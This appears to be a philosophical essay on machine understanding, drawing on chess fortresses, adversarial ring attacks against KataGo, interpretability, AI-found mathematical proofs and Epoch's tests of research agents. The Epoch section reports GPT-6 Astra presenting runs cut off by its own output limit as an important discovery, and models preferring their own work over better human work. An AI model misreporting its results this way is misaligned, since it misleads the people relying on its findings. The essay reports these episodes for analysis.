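Some trained networks seem to have a concept of a fortress, a position in which the side with less material can still hold a draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports a fortress from a game between Leela and Stockfish. A transformer with about 240 million parameters gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish scored the position at +7 for its own side after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. The paper chose this example to show the network's strengths, so it doesn't establish how often such networks judge fortresses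 correctly, but it does show that engines don't inevitably misjudge them.

### The ring that Go programs misread

The most striking failures come from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any person.

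In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

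The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for KataGo to beat the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its method from its games and used it without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The method worked even when the researcher gave the bot a nine-stone head start.

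KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, which stopped the original attacker almost completely. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Repair | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
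|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Same repair, May 2024 version | A larger, longer ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A stretched ring | 81% | 512 |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | A ring with several small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the third system won only 4% when that system searched about 4,000 positions per move, though a different attacker still won 42% at 65,536 positions per move. The attacker that won 91% of its games took about 6% as much computing to train as the program it beat, and the one that won 81% took under 5%.

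KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that the method breaks down on large groups. For example, a method that counts empty points by passing totals from stone to stone would work along a line, but around a ring it might count the same points more than once. The transformer lost too, so convolution isn't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that only plays against copies of itself rarely has to defend a ring against an opponent who is trying to capture it, so it gets little practice. Similarly, FourCastNet had no strong cyclones to learn from when researchers removed them from its training data.

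### Gaps in a grasp of the game

KataGo probably has something that agrees with the human concept of a safe group on the shapes that usually arise when strong programs play each other, and disagrees with it on some others. It judges ordinary groups better than any person does, which would be hard to explain if it had no understanding of Go. But it misjudges rings, and the rule for capturing stones doesn't mention shape, so a player who fully understood what makes a group safe would apply that knowledge to a ring. If understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, KataGo's understanding is partial, and the attacks show some of the shapes on which it fails.

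People have blind spots too. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand chess. Some of the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another, perhaps out of habit, which is somewhat like Leela's forgotten puzzles. The attacker in the KataGo study could also play game after game against an opponent that never changed, which is impossible against a person.

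People and the programs differ most clearly in how they recover. A Go player who loses a ring is likely to be more careful next time, and Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the trick. The variations that defeated the retrained programs make little difference to a human defender. A novice can apply the warning to a ring of any size because they can connect it with the rule for capturing stones. Programmers wrote that rule into the code that runs KataGo's games, but its network's estimate of who is winning seems not to reflect the rule, at least for rings.

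## Whether a model can go beyond what its makers understand

A model can lack something that its makers know, as KataGo's network does when it misjudges a ring. If all the understanding in a model belonged to its makers, the model could never contain knowledge that they lacked. The first thing to check is how much people know about the networks they train.

### What the makers know

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a network's makers understand the training code far better than the trained network. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and people understand those lines and teach them to students. People can also inspect every one of the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat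 from a dog, or how a similar one picks a move in Go.

Their explanation is that some skills take far more rules to describe than others. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. People have long tried to put good play into books, but however many rules a reader learns, the ones left out still matter a lot. Recognising objects is similar, because the world is full of details that follow from no general principle. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. A network has to learn such facts from data, and no short formula could replace them.

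Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that if people had a good description of how a trained Go network works, they could use it to write a strong network without training it. Researchers can now explain how a small network adds modulo 113 and some of how Leela's chess network looks ahead. But nobody could write Leela's parameters by hand, so by this test people still lack a good description of how large networks work.

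The people who trained KataGo therefore understand how to produce a Go player, which is different from understanding Go. The network contains far more than they know, and no short rule would replace it, but the same is true of a telephone directory and its compilers, so these facts don't show that the network understands Go.

Freeborn would say that the directory fails because it doesn't compress anything. Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't put large networks in the same position, because a description can be much shorter than the data and still be too long for a person to read. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, so a list of the right labels takes about 12 million bits. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks for this task below about 100,000 parameters, which take 1.6 million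 bits at 16 bits each. Correcting the network's mistakes would take more bits, but the network also works on photographs that aren't in the list, so it may have found real regularities that nobody can read.

### A checkers program that beat its author

In the 1950s, long before deep learning, an IBM engineer named Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. It searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, much as a classical chess engine does. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, and the program adjusted their weights as it played.

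That alone shows little, since a program like Deep Blue can beat its author just by looking further ahead. The weights are more interesting, because Samuel didn't know what they should be and the program's own games determined them. But there were few of them, and he knew which feature each one belonged to, so he could read them and learn whatever the program had learned about checkers.

### Carrying out a method and finding one

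A fluid solver also gives answers that nobody could work out by hand, but few people think this shows understanding. Its makers know the method and why each step is there, and lack only the time to carry it out. A model goes beyond its makers in a more interesting sense if it finds a method or an argument that they didn't have.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, shows the difference. It concerns the zeros of a certain function, and it implies a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a smooth formula gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit applies at every larger number.

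Anyone can count primes with a method the ancient Greeks knew, and a computer can do it much faster. But counting can't prove the hypothesis, because there are always larger numbers to check. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and for more than 160 years nobody had one.

Fluid mechanics has a similar case. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations of motion can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2013, as Quanta Magazine recounts, Hou and Luo simulated a flow in a cylinder for which the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, might blow up. A solver can't settle the question without a mathematical argument, because it stores finite numbers on a finite grid, and growth that looks unstoppable might stop at a scale too small for the grid. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an argument proving that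 the Navier–Stokes equations break down, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports.

A neural network carries out a known method only in the sense that people know how to multiply and add. Nobody can look at the multiplications in a language model and explain why they led to a promising line of proof, whereas the solver's makers can explain why its pressure step leads to a better answer.

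A better objection is that people already have a method for finding any proof, which is to have a program write out every possible text in order of length and check each one. But if the shortest proof is 1,000 characters long and uses a set of 50 symbols, the program would have to check about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts, so the method is useless in practice. Anything that does find such a proof must have some way to narrow the search, and the people who wrote the training code did not put that in themselves.

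### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's main library, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

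People contributed a great deal to the proof. Earlier mathematicians posed the problem and built the theory behind the proof. In the summer, a member of Anthropic's staff had challenged an unreleased version of Claude to settle the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but, drawing on earlier human work, raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In the autumn, Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he chose where to try them next.

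After that, much of the argument seems to have come from Claude, some of it in areas where Alpöge had little expertise. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians quickly began trying to explain the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in classical language but did not prove any of them outright. The Lean files prove the theorem, but people cannot yet fully explain the proof.

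The mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog. A proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but Persiflage thinks the existence of a proof and its author's understanding are now "two quite different things". Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of Alpöge taking a book off a shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. Persiflage later accepted a reader's complaint that this image made Alpöge sound too passive. The image also makes the search sound too easy, since almost every book there is gibberish.

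De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be something people can grasp and share. For most of history, mathematicians could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and anyone with the training could then check it without trusting somebody else. This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof. But it doesn't support the idea that a model's understanding belongs entirely to its makers, because their complaint is that the people involved don't understand this proof. For the parts that people haven't worked through, either Claude had some grasp of why the argument works or nothing did.

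The evidence on that is mixed. Blind guessing would never have produced the proof, but Lean rejects every faulty step, so a system could get a long way by making many attempts and keeping the ones that pass. The original proof was also far longer than it had to be. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 300,000 lines and a compact one with 76,000. Even the longer one is less than a fiftieth of the original's length. Mathematicians' first drafts are often too long as well, but not usually by a factor of fifty. Claude seems to have been able to find a proof well before anyone, including Claude, had a clear overall view of the problem.

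### Hundreds of other problems

The Riemann hypothesis is one of several such cases. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI systems solved some of these problems, and people solved others with a lot of help from AI.

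Many of the recent results came from OpenAI, which released 372 papers on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve a problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs. People had chosen about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI says that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). So for most of these problems, people supplied the question and the training but did not steer the solution as Alpöge had.

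Some results of this kind are closer to a search than to a new theory. In July Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a system might find one without knowing why it works. Counterexamples are therefore weak evidence of understanding, but they are a minority of AI's results. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 papers. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human ones over the past decade.

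The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model got the trick from people, presumably through his papers. But Sauer was stunned by the solutions and called them deeply creative, although he knew better than almost anyone what the trick could do. If the makers' understanding includes everything mathematicians had published, it included the trick but not these two uses of it.

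People can sometimes come to understand a model's result afterwards. One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since made sense of the proof. As with the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, the idea came first from the model, and people then learned it. Experts have not yet made sense of many of the other papers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in those papers, if and when they understand them.

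### Reused ideas and missed findings

The same generation of models looks much less impressive at ordinary research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met that standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

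*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of missing a key finding from an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A researcher who understood the experiment would have suspected the limit first, because it can cut a model off before it answers even an easy question.

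Reusing ideas is a fairly mild criticism by itself. Sauer says that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them, and his own trick was most impressive where he hadn't thought of using it. Misreading a faulty experiment is more serious, because it suggests that Astra could run the experiment without understanding how its result depended on the settings.

People also provide more in mathematics, where an open problem comes with an exact statement and a checker can verify whether the model has solved it. At Epoch, the model had to decide what to test and how to interpret surprising numbers, with no checker like Lean to reject mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined tasks than at those that needed judgement. So a model can find arguments that nobody had found before and still miss something its makers would see at once.

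### When models help to build models

"Human-built" is already not quite accurate, because people don't make every part of a training pipeline. AlphaZero produced its own training games, and for some language models a second network supplies part of the objective. People still wrote the code that joins these parts, but models write code too, and a company could have one model design the next. Epoch's results suggest that people will keep checking the design for now, because planning experiments and reading the results correctly is a large part of that job.

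Suppose people build model A, A chooses the data and writes the training code for model B, and B does the same for model C, which forecasts floods. If whatever a designed process finds belongs to its designers, then the credit for C's forecasts passes back through B and A to the people who built A. Some rule like this is probably essential for assigning responsibility, because if C misses a flood, the town will want a company it can complain to.

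But the premise gives no reason to stop at those people. They learned their mathematics from teachers, who learned it from others, and, as in the argument from parity, none of them designed their own brains. We stop at the company because it can be held responsible for what it did.

Understanding doesn't pass back along the chain in the same way. A's builders may know nothing about rivers and may never have heard of C. Having started the process doesn't enable them to say how much higher the river would rise if the ground were already soaked, just as a retired teacher doesn't come to understand a theorem because a pupil's pupil has proved it. If C answers that question and many like it correctly, one can still deny that C understands floods, for instance because it isn't conscious, but one can't reasonably credit the understanding to A's builders instead.

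OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows the same separation between credit and understanding. Scientific American reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed. Mathematicians have good reasons to care who deserves the credit, but knowing that won't help anyone understand the proof better.

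However, a long chain would change what evidence people have. The best reason to deny that a look-up table understands anything is that people know exactly what went into it. If A chose B's data and B chose C's, people might not know how closely C's training resembled the cases they were testing it on. Chollet's way of judging skill against priors and experience would then be very hard to apply. Lillicrap and Kording advised studying the training code because people could at least explain that part. If a model wrote that code, people could still read it if it was short, but the reasons for choosing it over another program could be as hard to recover as the reasons for a move in Go.
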